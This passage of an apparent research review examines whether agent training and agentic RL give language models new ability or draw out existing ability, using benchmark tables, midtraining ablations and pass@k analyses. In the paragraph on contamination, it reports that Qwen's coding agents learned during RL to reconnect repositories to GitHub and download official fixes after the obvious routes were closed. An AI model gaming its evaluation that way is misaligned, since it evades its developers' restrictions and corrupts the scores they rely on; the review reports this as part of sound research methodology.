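| MMLU | 87.87 | 87.73 | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.14 | 91.18 | +0.04 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.89 | 80.52 | −0.37 |
| GPQA | 73.54 | 74.49 | +0.95 |
| SuperGPQA | 58.70 | 57.45 | −1.25 |
| *Average of the five* | 78.43 | 78.27 | −0.15 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.0 | 71.1 | +55.1 |

The difference in differences is 55.1 − (−0.15), or about 55 points. A ceiling on knowledge scores can't explain this gap, because SuperGPQA had 41 points left to gain and fell slightly. In log-odds, the SWE-bench score rose by 2.56 and the GPQA score by 0.05.

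The two SWE-bench scores come from different set-ups, though. The Klear team capped runs at 200 steps and 64,000 tokens of context, while Qwen allowed 300 turns. The Klear team's scaffold was a version of Qwen's with an extra editing tool, which raised the scores of three Claude models by 1 to 2 points, so the scaffold probably didn't lower the assistant's score, but the tighter limits may have. Even if Qwen's limits had doubled the assistant's score, the difference in differences would still be about 39 points. The coding model's score seems reliable, since *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports 72.4 for it in another scaffold.

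Malformed tool calls are also unlikely to explain the assistant's 16%. In the Klear team's comparison, the assistant scored 70.3 on BFCL v3, a test of function calling. Qwen3-Coder-480B scored slightly lower, at 68.7, yet it fixes 69.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

The 55-point figure compares two products, so it can't show how much of the gain came from agent data. The coding model's training was also far from a modest effort. Qwen midtrained it on trillions of tokens, including about 600 billion from whole code repositories, then fine-tuned it and trained several specialist versions, some with RL. One specialist practised programming problems that take a single reply. The model's average on four maths contests rose by 10.7 points, so the extra training clearly improved more than agentic work. With maths as the comparison instead of knowledge, the difference in differences falls to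 about 44 points.

### NVIDIA's midtraining experiment

Singhal and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of agent data, because they varied midtraining and kept the subsequent SFT the same. They midtrained one copy of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 100 billion tokens of their full mix, and a second copy on 100 billion tokens of the mix without agent trajectories. A third copy got no midtraining. All three then got 100 billion tokens of SFT. Each table cell gives pass@1, then pass@3 for the SWE-bench tests and pass@8 for Terminal-Bench.

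| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 / 69.8 | 55.9 / 72.7 | 22.9 / 44.9 |
| Without trajectories | 60.5 / 72.6 | 57.1 / 72.7 | 18.5 / 34.8 |
| Full mix | 63.5 / 73.2 | 59.6 / 74.0 | 25.1 / 43.8 |

Trajectories made up a tenth of the mix but accounted for most of the gain. The two midtrained copies were trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of training can't explain the difference between them.

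The gains are small enough for noise to matter. When the team later retested two of these models before a short RL run, the one without midtraining scored 61.2 on SWE-bench Verified and the one with the full mix scored 63.2, a lead of 2.0 points, down from 3.8. The lead stayed at about 2 points or more through 20 steps of RL, but the team trained each model only once.

The SFT data also contained about 430,000 agent trajectories, mostly generated by Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the first few hundred trajectories, which matter most for the headroom hypothesis.

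In the main run, the team started from a long-context version of the same model and midtrained for up to 500 billion tokens, again with identical SFT:

| Midtraining tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 / 72.2 | 55.8 / 72.3 | 32.0 / 41.5 | 22.6 / 43.8 |
| 100 billion | 64.1 / 74.0 | 57.4 / 71.7 | 34.9 / 45.1 | 22.5 / 44.9 |
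| 500 billion | 64.5 / 75.0 | 62.8 / 77.0 | 35.5 / 45.4 | 23.6 / 46.1 |

Most of the improvement on Verified and on Pro, a harder version, came in the first 100 billion tokens, while Multilingual scores kept improving after that. Because pass@k rose on all four benchmarks, Singhal and colleagues conclude that midtraining expanded the range of problems the model can solve, rather than only making it more reliable. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because pass@3 can also rise when a model more reliably fixes bugs it could already fix occasionally. The rise in pass@8 on Terminal-Bench amounts to two tasks.

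Some of the gain came from using context more efficiently. Without midtraining, 4.1% of runs on SWE-bench Pro failed because they filled the context window, compared with 0.6% after 500 billion tokens of midtraining. If the runs that no longer failed this way succeeded about as often as the others, they would account for a little over 1 of the 3.5 points gained on that benchmark.

Results for the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super were mixed. After 280 billion tokens of midtraining and full SFT, its score rose from 11.7 to 15.7 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks that people wrote from scratch, and from 72.9 to 74.3 on SWE-bench Verified. Its score fell by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and by 2.1 points on SWE-bench Pro.

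The largest effects appeared when the team changed the scaffold. These are SWE-bench Verified scores for the three Lightning models in the 100-billion-token experiment:

| Scaffold | No midtraining | Without trajectories | Full mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 |
| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 |
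| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |

The full mix added 3.8 points in OpenHands but an average of 13.2 in the other five scaffolds, where the version without trajectories gained only 1.9. Super showed the same pattern after 65 billion tokens and a shorter round of SFT, gaining 0.6 points in OpenHands and 8.6 elsewhere.

Without midtraining, Lightning fixed about 60% of the bugs in one scaffold but only 42% to 52% of the same bugs in the others, despite all its agent training. This is good evidence of format mismatch in a modern model. Training on trajectories from more than ten scaffolds closed most of that gap. The team didn't test an equal number of trajectories from a single scaffold, so the variety of scaffolds may have mattered less than the number of trajectories.

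A difference in differences can mislead because it rises when knowledge scores fall. At the learning rate used for Lightning, 100 billion tokens of midtraining lowered its scores from 79.4 to 76.8 on MMLU, from 64.3 to 63.3 on MMLU-Pro and from 79.7 to 61.7 on a set of maths problems. The team measured these before SFT, which may have reversed some of the decline. In OpenHands, the difference in differences is 3.8 − (−1.8), or 5.6 points, and about a third of it comes from the model getting worse at knowledge questions. On Super, with a lower learning rate, average knowledge scores barely changed.

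### Fine-tuning models that others had released

Outside groups can fine-tune a company's public checkpoints, though they can't repeat its midtraining. In the table, the Klear team's "before" score is for Qwen's own post-trained version of the same base model. Kimi-Dev's score of about 38.5 is an estimate from counts of successful runs.

| Project | Starting checkpoint | Agent data | Benchmark | Before | After |
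|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLI-Gym | Qwen3-32B, post-trained | 291 trajectories | Terminal-Bench 1.0 | 10.3 | 32.4 |
| | | The same plus 48,000 software trajectories | | 10.3 | 38.9 |
| | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 291 trajectories | | 25.0 | 39.5 |
| | | The same plus 48,000 software trajectories | | 25.0 | 46.1 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | Qwen3-32B, post-trained | 100,000 trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1 | 54.0 |
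| | | | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Klear-AgentForge | Qwen3-8B base | 2.4 billion tokens, then RL | SWE-bench Verified | 8.0 | 39.4 |
| Kimi-Dev | Qwen2.5-72B base | 5,016 trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | – | About 38.5 |
| | The same after software training | 5,016 trajectories | | – | 48.6 |

*CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a small amount of training data can greatly improve models on agentic tasks. The researchers had an agent break working software environments on purpose, for example by corrupting system libraries, and then had strong models repair them. From 1,655 such tasks, they kept 291 successful repairs. In their summary, they attribute the full gain of 21 to 29 points on Terminal-Bench 1.0 to these repairs, but the best models had first trained on 48,000 software trajectories. Training on the 291 repairs alone added 22.1 points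 to the smaller model and 14.5 to the larger one. These are still large gains from very little data, and far larger than noise on 80 tasks would explain. With the software trajectories included, improvement levelled off after about 200 repairs.

An early jump that soon levels off fits the format-mismatch explanation. The differences between task categories fit it less well. The smaller model improved by more than 20 points in system administration, security and debugging but still did poorly in games and scientific computing, which should also have improved if the model had lacked only the format.

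*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenThoughts-Agent project raised Qwen3-32B's average over seven benchmarks from 22.8 to 44.8 by fine-tuning it on 100,000 trajectories. The team set five of the seven aside until it had finished designing the data, and the average gain on those five was 22.1 points, about the same as on the other two. The gains ranged from 41 points on medical record tasks to 3.5 on Aider Polyglot, a set of short code-editing exercises. In programming, the training helped much more with the long repairs in SWE-bench Verified, where the score rose by 24.9 points, than with Aider Polyglot's short edits.

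One of the project's experiments separates the effects of format and content unusually well. The researchers collected task descriptions from 95 sources and had the same teacher, GLM-4.7, attempt them in the same scaffold. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from each source. All the copies learned from the same format, but their scores on 100 SWE-bench bugs ranged from 0% to 32.3%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 5.3%. The worst source was the operating-system tasks from the 2023 *AgentTuning* project. Easy tasks may have taught the model to stop too soon, so habits could explain part of the range, but learning how to write a command was clearly not enough to score well.

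The 8B model's score also kept rising with more data, from 24.3% with 10,000 trajectories to 26.3% with about 32,000 and 39.7% with 100,000. Most of the gain came after 32,000 trajectories, which looks more like learning a skill than learning a format.

The Klear team started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, so its model and Qwen's official one share the same pretraining. SFT brought Klear's model to 38.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and RL raised that only to 40.4%. The final model, which merges specialists in coding and tool use, scored 39.4%. When the team trained a different version of Qwen3-8B on the same agent data, one that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, scores on almost every test fell to 0. That model generated so much reasoning before each tool call that it ran out of tokens. Earlier post-training can therefore prevent a model from completing agentic tasks even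 after it has trained on many agent examples.

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model benefits from learning the component skills before agent training. They trained the Qwen2.5-72B base model to find the faulty file, write the fix and write a test, each as a separate question with one reply. This training had three stages: midtraining, SFT on long reasoning and RL. They then fine-tuned the original base model and the version from each stage on the same 5,016 agent trajectories.

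The version from the final stage, trained on about 100 trajectories, matched the original base model trained on all 5,016. After training on the full set, the original fixed bugs in 578 of 1,500 runs and the final version in 718. Of the 140 additional successes, 121 were already correct when the agent finished its first fix, before it reran any tests, so most of the difference comes from better repairs and little from better checking.

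This result supports part of the headroom hypothesis, namely that a model that already has the skills can learn to use them as an agent from very few examples. But it also suggests that much of the difference between weak and strong agents comes from skills that a model can learn without acting as an agent. Midtraining didn't fully separate these skills from agent training, because its data included 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent-like interaction. The model trained on them four times, so they made up about 80 of the 150 billion midtraining tokens.

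The main results of these four projects are agentic and coding scores and include no knowledge exam. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on coding and tool use, but not on factual knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on R2E-Gym, a public software-agent dataset.

| Benchmark | Before | After agent training |
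|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.0 | 26.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 37.2 | 24.1 |
| FullStackBench, programming problems | 53.8 | 47.7 |
| OJBench, programming contests | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| BFCL, function calls | 23.2 | 15.8 |
| τ-bench, customer service with tools | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

Bug fixing improved while ordinary programming got worse, so rescaling the scores couldn't remove the difference. The SWE-bench score rose 22.2 points and the score on the three programming tests fell 7.2, a difference in differences of about 29 points. With τ-bench as the agentic task instead, the figure is about 5 points, and both the τ-bench and programming scores fell. The training improved bug fixing but not agentic performance in general. OpenThoughts-Agent, with more varied tasks, didn't show this narrowing on its seven benchmarks.

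### What else could explain the gains

A new release can include many changes besides agent training, so comparing it with an earlier checkpoint may not isolate the effect of agent training. Qwen's coding model is the clearest example, because it was also trained on trillions of extra tokens and on single-reply tasks. NVIDIA's comparison of training mixes with and without trajectories avoids this problem, as do the projects that fine-tuned one fixed checkpoint.

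As in the projects of 2023, most of these models may have copied strategies from stronger teachers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the trajectories for Kimi-Dev, GLM-4.7 produced those for OpenThoughts-Agent, and stronger models solved the CLI-Gym tasks. But Raoof and colleagues found that, of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex was the best at the benchmarks and the worst teacher. Students trained on its trajectories fixed 21.7% of the SWE-bench bugs, compared with 33.3% for students of Kimi K2.5. A student may learn more from a teacher whose working style it can imitate.

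The scaffold can also favour the trained model. Lin and colleagues used OpenHands both to collect their 291 repairs and to test the model. That may be why the repairs helped the 32B model almost twice as much as 48,000 software trajectories did, although the repairs were also closer to the test in subject. Qwen found that training on a wider variety of tool-call templates raised scores on SWE-bench Verified even when the amount of data stayed the same.

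Even the scores from before agent training are uncertain. For Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified, *ANTE* (2026) lists 23.2. The Klear team gives 18.8 without reasoning in one table and 23.0 in another, and Raoof and colleagues give 29.1 with the better of two scaffolds. The gain to 54.0 is therefore about 25 to 35 points, depending on the baseline.

Contamination can also inflate the gain, because a better agent is better at exploiting leaks. During RL, Qwen's coding agents learned to reconnect a project to GitHub and download the official fix, even after the team had removed the obvious routes, so Qwen had to block such commands. A chat-tuned model that barely explores the repository would rarely find such a leak, so the leak would raise the score after agent training more than the score before it. NVIDIA removed SWE-bench repositories and their copies from its code data, and its gain on DeepSWE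 doesn't depend on public fixes.

Some papers use "base" for models that have already had chat training, which causes a different kind of error. *ANTE* gives "base-model" scores of 1.8 and 4.0 for the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, but Wang and colleagues list the same figures for the Instruct versions, which had already had chat training. Lin and colleagues also call Qwen3-235B Instruct a base model. A reader who took the label literally would conclude from low scores like those for Qwen2.5-Coder that pretraining had left the models almost unable to do agentic tasks, when chat training may have contributed to the problem.

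After these corrections, the CLI-Gym result still shows that a few hundred examples can substantially raise a chat-era model's score on similar tasks in a familiar scaffold. The NVIDIA experiment shows that trajectories add something that ordinary code data doesn't, mostly in less familiar scaffolds. Kimi-Dev and the 95-source experiment show that format is only part of what agent training teaches. The 55-point figure for Qwen shows that agentic scores can change greatly while knowledge scores stay the same, but it isn't a sound estimate of the effect of agent training.

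### Which checkpoints would allow a clean test

The test should start from a checkpoint saved before any training on agent trajectories. Qwen has released a base version of its coding model, but it was probably saved after midtraining, which included trajectories from six scaffolds. Qwen would also need to release the earlier checkpoint.

Researchers could then fine-tune three copies of the model on equal numbers of tokens. The first would get only conversations, the second would get conversations and agent trajectories for fixing bugs, and the third would get conversations and the same bugs rewritten as single questions, such as which file is at fault or what the fix should be. If the second copy beat the third on agentic tasks, practice in acting would have taught it something beyond the content of the bugs and fixes. The trajectories should come from the model's own successful attempts,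 so that it doesn't gain skill by imitating a teacher model.

The evaluation should use new tasks and at least one scaffold absent from the training data. Starting scores on the knowledge questions and the agentic tasks should be similar. Each copy would also need several training runs, since the score of one of NVIDIA's models changed by 1.5 points when the team merely retested it.

NVIDIA has already trained the most expensive part of such a set, the two Lightning models, one midtrained with trajectories and one without. If it released both, outside researchers could fine-tune each one only on chat data and measure what the trajectories added before further agent training obscured the difference.

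## Does agentic reinforcement learning bring out old ability or create new ability?

Suppose a chat-tuned model solves 20% of a set of agentic tasks, and 60% after long agentic RL. If the RL mostly brought out ability the model already had, an evaluator might have got part of the way to 60% much earlier by allowing more attempts, writing a better prompt or training on a few hundred trajectories. If the RL created the ability, 20% was an accurate measure of what the chat-tuned model could do, and the 40-point gain was not headroom.

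Researchers usually try to tell these cases apart by giving the model from before RL many attempts at each task. If it eventually solves the same tasks as the RL-trained model, RL has mainly made it more reliable. Early results on maths problems pointed strongly that way, but results for agents conflict.

### Base models catch up on maths and code

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were well ahead on a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the earlier models caught up and then overtook them. In one experiment, the team trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 2,000 maths problems and also tested it on 821 new ones:

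| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the new problems, the single-attempt score nearly tripled, but the number of problems the model solved at least once fell by about 43. A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME contest at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

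Yue and colleagues argue that RL can only reinforce what a model writes, and almost everything it writes resembles its pretraining. Attempts that differ greatly from pretraining are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. Imitating a stronger teacher avoids this limit. In their tests, a Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Most of the agent-tuning projects described earlier also used stronger teachers, so some of their gains may have been new ability.

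### Lucky guesses and short training runs

One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, an RL-trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

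Guessing probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to the AIME problems it found hardest. Of the six problems where they could reach a clear judgment, five had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard. Wen and colleagues used a model with only 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning, although they checked its reliability by hand.

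Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers should improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, GRPO gives the two kinds of attempt these average advantages, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

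flawed: −p(α − β)/σ

With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a sound attempt gets 1.46 on average and a flawed one −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. This only works if p is above zero, because the model has to produce some sound attempts before RL can reinforce them. By this argument, RL could make rare good reasoning frequent, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' account.

Another objection is that most experiments stopped too early or trained on a single subject. Wen and colleagues cite work in which RL raised pass@k, in one case for up to 1,024 attempts. Longer training lowered pass@256 in the experiment above, but 450 steps on maths alone is weak evidence about longer, more varied training. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that RL might produce new ability if models could act over several turns and learn from the results.

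### Attempts and rounds of interaction

Zhai and colleagues tested that suggestion in April 2026. Their measure, PASS@(k, T), is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt is limited to T rounds of tool use. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is called the base model in the paper, but it had already been through chat training, so the experiment tests the step from chat tuning to agent tuning. The researchers trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions and another with SFT on one demonstration for each of those questions. The agent's only tool was a search over ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant.

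They then ran each model 64 times on 100 new questions that call for chained searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, an agent first has to find out who the director is. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly at least once:

| Searches allowed per attempt | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 | 54 |
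| 2 | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

With five searches and a single attempt, the original model scored 36.3% and the RL version 33.5%. The RL version moved ahead at about four attempts, and its lead grew to 4 points at 64 attempts. This reverses the pattern in maths, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. With five searches, the RL version solved five questions that the original didn't, and missed one that the original solved. If training had made no difference, each of those six questions would have been equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 22% of the time. With twice as many questions and a ten-to-two split, that figure would be 4%.

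The result also changed during training. A checkpoint saved 150 steps before the end solved 78 questions, only one more than the original model. The researchers trained one model of one size and didn't vary the sampling temperature, which controls how random the attempts are.

The table also doesn't support the explanation that RL taught the model to chain searches. The RL version was four questions ahead when each attempt allowed only one search, and its lead was no larger with five searches. Zhai and colleagues say that RL reweighted strategies the model already had, which sounds more like bringing out old ability than creating new ability.

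The comparison between RL and SFT is stronger. The RL model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved one that the RL model missed. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. This is one of several comparisons in the paper, and each method had only one training run, but the result suggests that RL preserved more of the original model's range than this kind of SFT did. Over 64 attempts at a question, the original model tried an average of about 40 different sequences of searches, compared with 46 for the RL model and 15 for the SFT model.

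The demonstrations may have been the problem, since the researchers assembled them from the questions' annotated evidence using a fixed pattern. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the source of demonstrations matters a great deal. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a code tool reached a pass@32 of 75.7 on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on complete, real tool-use runs, but 35.2 after fine-tuning on written solutions with some steps replaced by tool calls.

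The more recent *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports Zhai and colleagues' main finding. Its RL-trained model also stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, unlike in earlier single-turn experiments.

### One model starts and another finishes

An agent may fail because it never gets close to a solution, or because it gets close and then makes a mistake. In September 2026, Liu and Qian separated these two causes by having one checkpoint start each task and another finish it. They used existing pairs of Qwen-family models, with one model in each pair trained with SFT and the other with RL.

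Their clearest results come from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. The first model had up to 48 actions to reach a point where exactly two more correct actions would complete the task. A program checked the possible pairs of actions to confirm this. The researchers then recreated that point twice, with the same history, and gave each model two actions to finish.

Over 120 runs each, the SFT model reached such a point 13.3% of the time and the RL model 82.5%. From 115 identical positions, the SFT model finished 56.5% of the tasks and the RL model 95.7%. RL had therefore improved both parts of the run. The success rates for all four combinations were:

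| Model that starts | SFT model finishes | RL model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.8 | 12.5 |
| RL | 48.3 | 79.2 |

Each figure is the rate of reaching a good position multiplied by the rate of finishing from there. With the RL model in both roles, the figure is 0.825 × 0.960, or 79.2%. Using the RL model only for the last two actions adds 6.7 points, and using it only for the start adds 42.5. Using it for both adds 73.4, more than the two separate gains combined, because better finishing helps more when more runs reach a good position.

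On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, the second model took over just before the first model's last reply. Whether RL worked better at the start or the finish depended on the models' size. With 7-billion-parameter models, using RL only for the start scored 38.9%, compared with 29.4% for using it only for the finish. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, using RL only for the finish did better, scoring 14.4% compared with 7.8%.

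Many of the SFT model's failures look like bad habits. Of the 104 household runs in which it never got within two actions of success, 102 ended with the model repeating actions that changed nothing. In another case, it was holding a pencil that it had to put on a shelf. It wrote that it should go to the nearest shelf, then wasted one of its two actions looking around the room.

Yet extra attempts might not have revealed much hidden ability. The SFT model made four attempts at each of 30 tasks, and its 16 good positions came from only six tasks. If its chances had been the same on every task, they would have been spread over about 13 tasks. On most tasks it got stuck every time, though getting stuck is weak evidence about whether it knew how to do the chore.

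This experiment compares RL with SFT, so it can't show what the models could do before any agent training. The SFT baseline also seems to have been weak. In *AgentTuning*, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 completed 84% of its household tasks after SFT alone. The test conditions differed, but this result makes it doubtful that RL was necessary for such a large gain.

### Ability that the tool format hid

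The best example of old ability in these studies comes from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Yu, Yang and colleagues tested it without tools, then in an agent format with tools, and again in the agent format after SFT and RL:

| Test | Without tools, before training | With tools, before training | With tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 17.9 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 47.4 | 16.3 | 70.0 |
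| GPQA Diamond | 52.0 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 35.1 | 23.0 | 26.8 |

The untrained model did much worse with tools than without them, even though tools should make these problems easier. Agent training raised its AIME 2024 score with tools by 54.7 points, but the first 45.4 only brought it back to its original score without tools. On the programming test, the trained model with tools still scored below the untrained model without them. Someone who saw only the agentic scores would greatly overestimate how much mathematics the training had taught.

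The study also tracked pass@32 during RL. With two training recipes, pass@32 and the average score both rose by more than 10 points. A recipe that kept the model closer to its starting point raised the average, but with the usual trade-off in pass@32. Yu, Yang and colleagues conclude that RL with tools can widen the range of problems a model can solve if it allows enough exploration.

Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems. With the better recipe, the model averaged 70.9% on AIME 2024, still below its pass@32 of 75.7% before RL, so the whole rise in the average could have come from problems it already solved occasionally.

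### Post-training can also narrow what agents solve

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, testing 14 pairs of base and post-trained models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, on online shopping and two tests of multi-turn tool use. Each model had up to 128 attempts per task. The base models used a simple scaffold with a forgiving format for tool calls, which raised their average pass@32 on one of the tool tests from 15 to 49.

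The post-trained models usually won on a single attempt, but in most settings the base models overtook them with enough attempts. The largest Gemma 4 model shows what changed on the shopping tasks:

| Version | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| Post-trained | 26.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model completely reliable on about a quarter of the tasks, but it also more than tripled the share that the model never solved in 128 attempts. Oh et al. call this sharpening because the model concentrates on fewer ways of doing each task.

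To measure it, they average how much pass@k still has to rise before reaching pass@K, as a share of the tasks that fail on the first attempt:

S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / ((K − 1)(1 − pass@1)), summed over k from 1 to K − 1

The "sharpening tax" is S for the base model minus S for the post-trained one. With K = 128, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The tax can be positive even when a model hasn't lost coverage. Suppose a base model scores 40% with one attempt and 60% with two, while the post-trained version scores 60% and 70%. S(2) is 0.33 for the base model and 0.25 for the post-trained one, so the tax is positive even though post-training improved both scores. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax combines lost coverage with success in fewer attempts.

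The crossovers are better evidence, but the comparison favoured the base models in some ways. The post-trained models ran with their reasoning mode off and in each benchmark's default scaffold. On the shopping tasks, a less consistent model may also find the right product partly because it buys something different on each attempt. Like other recent base models, these may have trained on agent data before post-training.

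Oh and colleagues also ran their own RL on two puzzle games, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same chat-tuned model that Zhai and colleagues used. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in FrozenLake it crosses a grid without falling into holes. The scores are averages over five training runs with PPO:

| Game | Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | None | 20.7 | 76.6 |
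| | Standard RL | 46.5 | 55.0 |
| | RL with adjusted sampling | 61.1 | 69.7 |
| FrozenLake | None | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| | Standard RL | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| | RL with adjusted sampling | 65.0 | 80.0 |

The adjusted version makes the model's attempts more random on tasks it keeps failing and less random on those it has mastered. This recovered about two thirds of the lost coverage in Sokoban and two fifths in FrozenLake, so part of the narrowing was a side effect of the training recipe. RL on the same starting model may have enabled it to answer a few more chained-search questions, but it clearly reduced coverage in these games by 15 to 22 points. The pattern that Yue and colleagues found in maths therefore also appears in some agentic tasks.

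### What a limited number of attempts can show

Whether RL creates ability is a trivial question if the model is allowed unlimited attempts. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so it would eventually write a successful run for any task that has one, and no training could add a task to the set it can solve. Zhai and colleagues' formal definition has this problem because it allows unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues note that even random text would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries.

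Like headroom, this question is useful only with a stated budget of attempts. If a model fails all n independent attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 4.6% for 64 attempts, 2.3% for 128 and 0.3% for 1,024. The original model could therefore have had a success rate of a few percent on the five questions that only the RL agent solved in Zhai and colleagues' test.

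An agent with a 5% success rate has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts. RL that raises the rate from 5% to 60% therefore mostly saves time for an attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked, but it makes the agent usable for someone who can't pick out the one good research report in twenty.

Correct answers can be misleading too, if they are easy to guess. Zhai and colleagues also tested comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first. Their SFT model got 67 of 100 right at least once without searching, probably because these questions often have only two plausible answers.

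Repeated attempts are least informative on long tasks, because a model that usually gets each step right may still almost never finish. If RL then made each step more reliable, the model might finish most of the time, and almost any test with a practical number of attempts would make this look like new ability. Having the earlier model take over a run at several points can show whether it could already do the separate parts, but not whether it could have put them together.

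### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with at most 35 billion parameters, and their RL runs were tiny compared with those of large developers. Zhai and colleagues trained on 200 questions for about 55 hours on one GPU. DeepSeek used more than 400 times as many tasks for V3.2. A run as large as DeepSeek's could find strategies that the starting model would almost never produce, then build on them.

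There is some evidence that larger models have more old ability to bring out. In the shopping tasks, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model hadn't caught up with its post-trained version after 128 attempts, while the 31-billion-parameter base model caught up after about three. Oh and colleagues saw a similar trend in other model families. But the developers didn't disclose their full training recipes, so size may not be the only cause.

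NVIDIA's midtraining raised both pass@1 and pass@k, but it consisted of imitation, so it isn't evidence about RL. Oh and colleagues cite the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that post-training mostly cultivates potential already in the base model. He adds that this may be less true of compute-heavy RL at the frontier. Oh and colleagues leave that question open, and outside researchers can't test it on the strongest closed models because the companies don't release their pre-RL checkpoints.

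## Do external scaffolds still raise scores as much as they did?

If agent training has used up headroom, a better scaffold should add less to newer models than it added to older ones. This indirect test requires access only to the finished models, not to a pre-RL checkpoint. On software tasks, the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds seems to have shrunk from tens of points in 2024 to a few points or none in 2026. Some recent studies still find large effects, but they mostly measure cost, use a weaker baseline or test other kinds of work.

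### The gap in late 2024

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks two kinds of agent on SWE-bench over time. One is the strongest model of the day in a minimal ReAct loop, where the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. The other is the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built by then. (The report calls the first kind "base models", but it means models with little scaffolding, not models before post-training.)

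For most of the period, a new model in the simple loop couldn't match the previous generation's best agent. The gain from scaffolding peaked in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by "almost 40%", which could mean 40 percentage points or a relative increase of 40%. Starace cites a separate estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. That is a gain of 29 points, so the gap was large on either reading.

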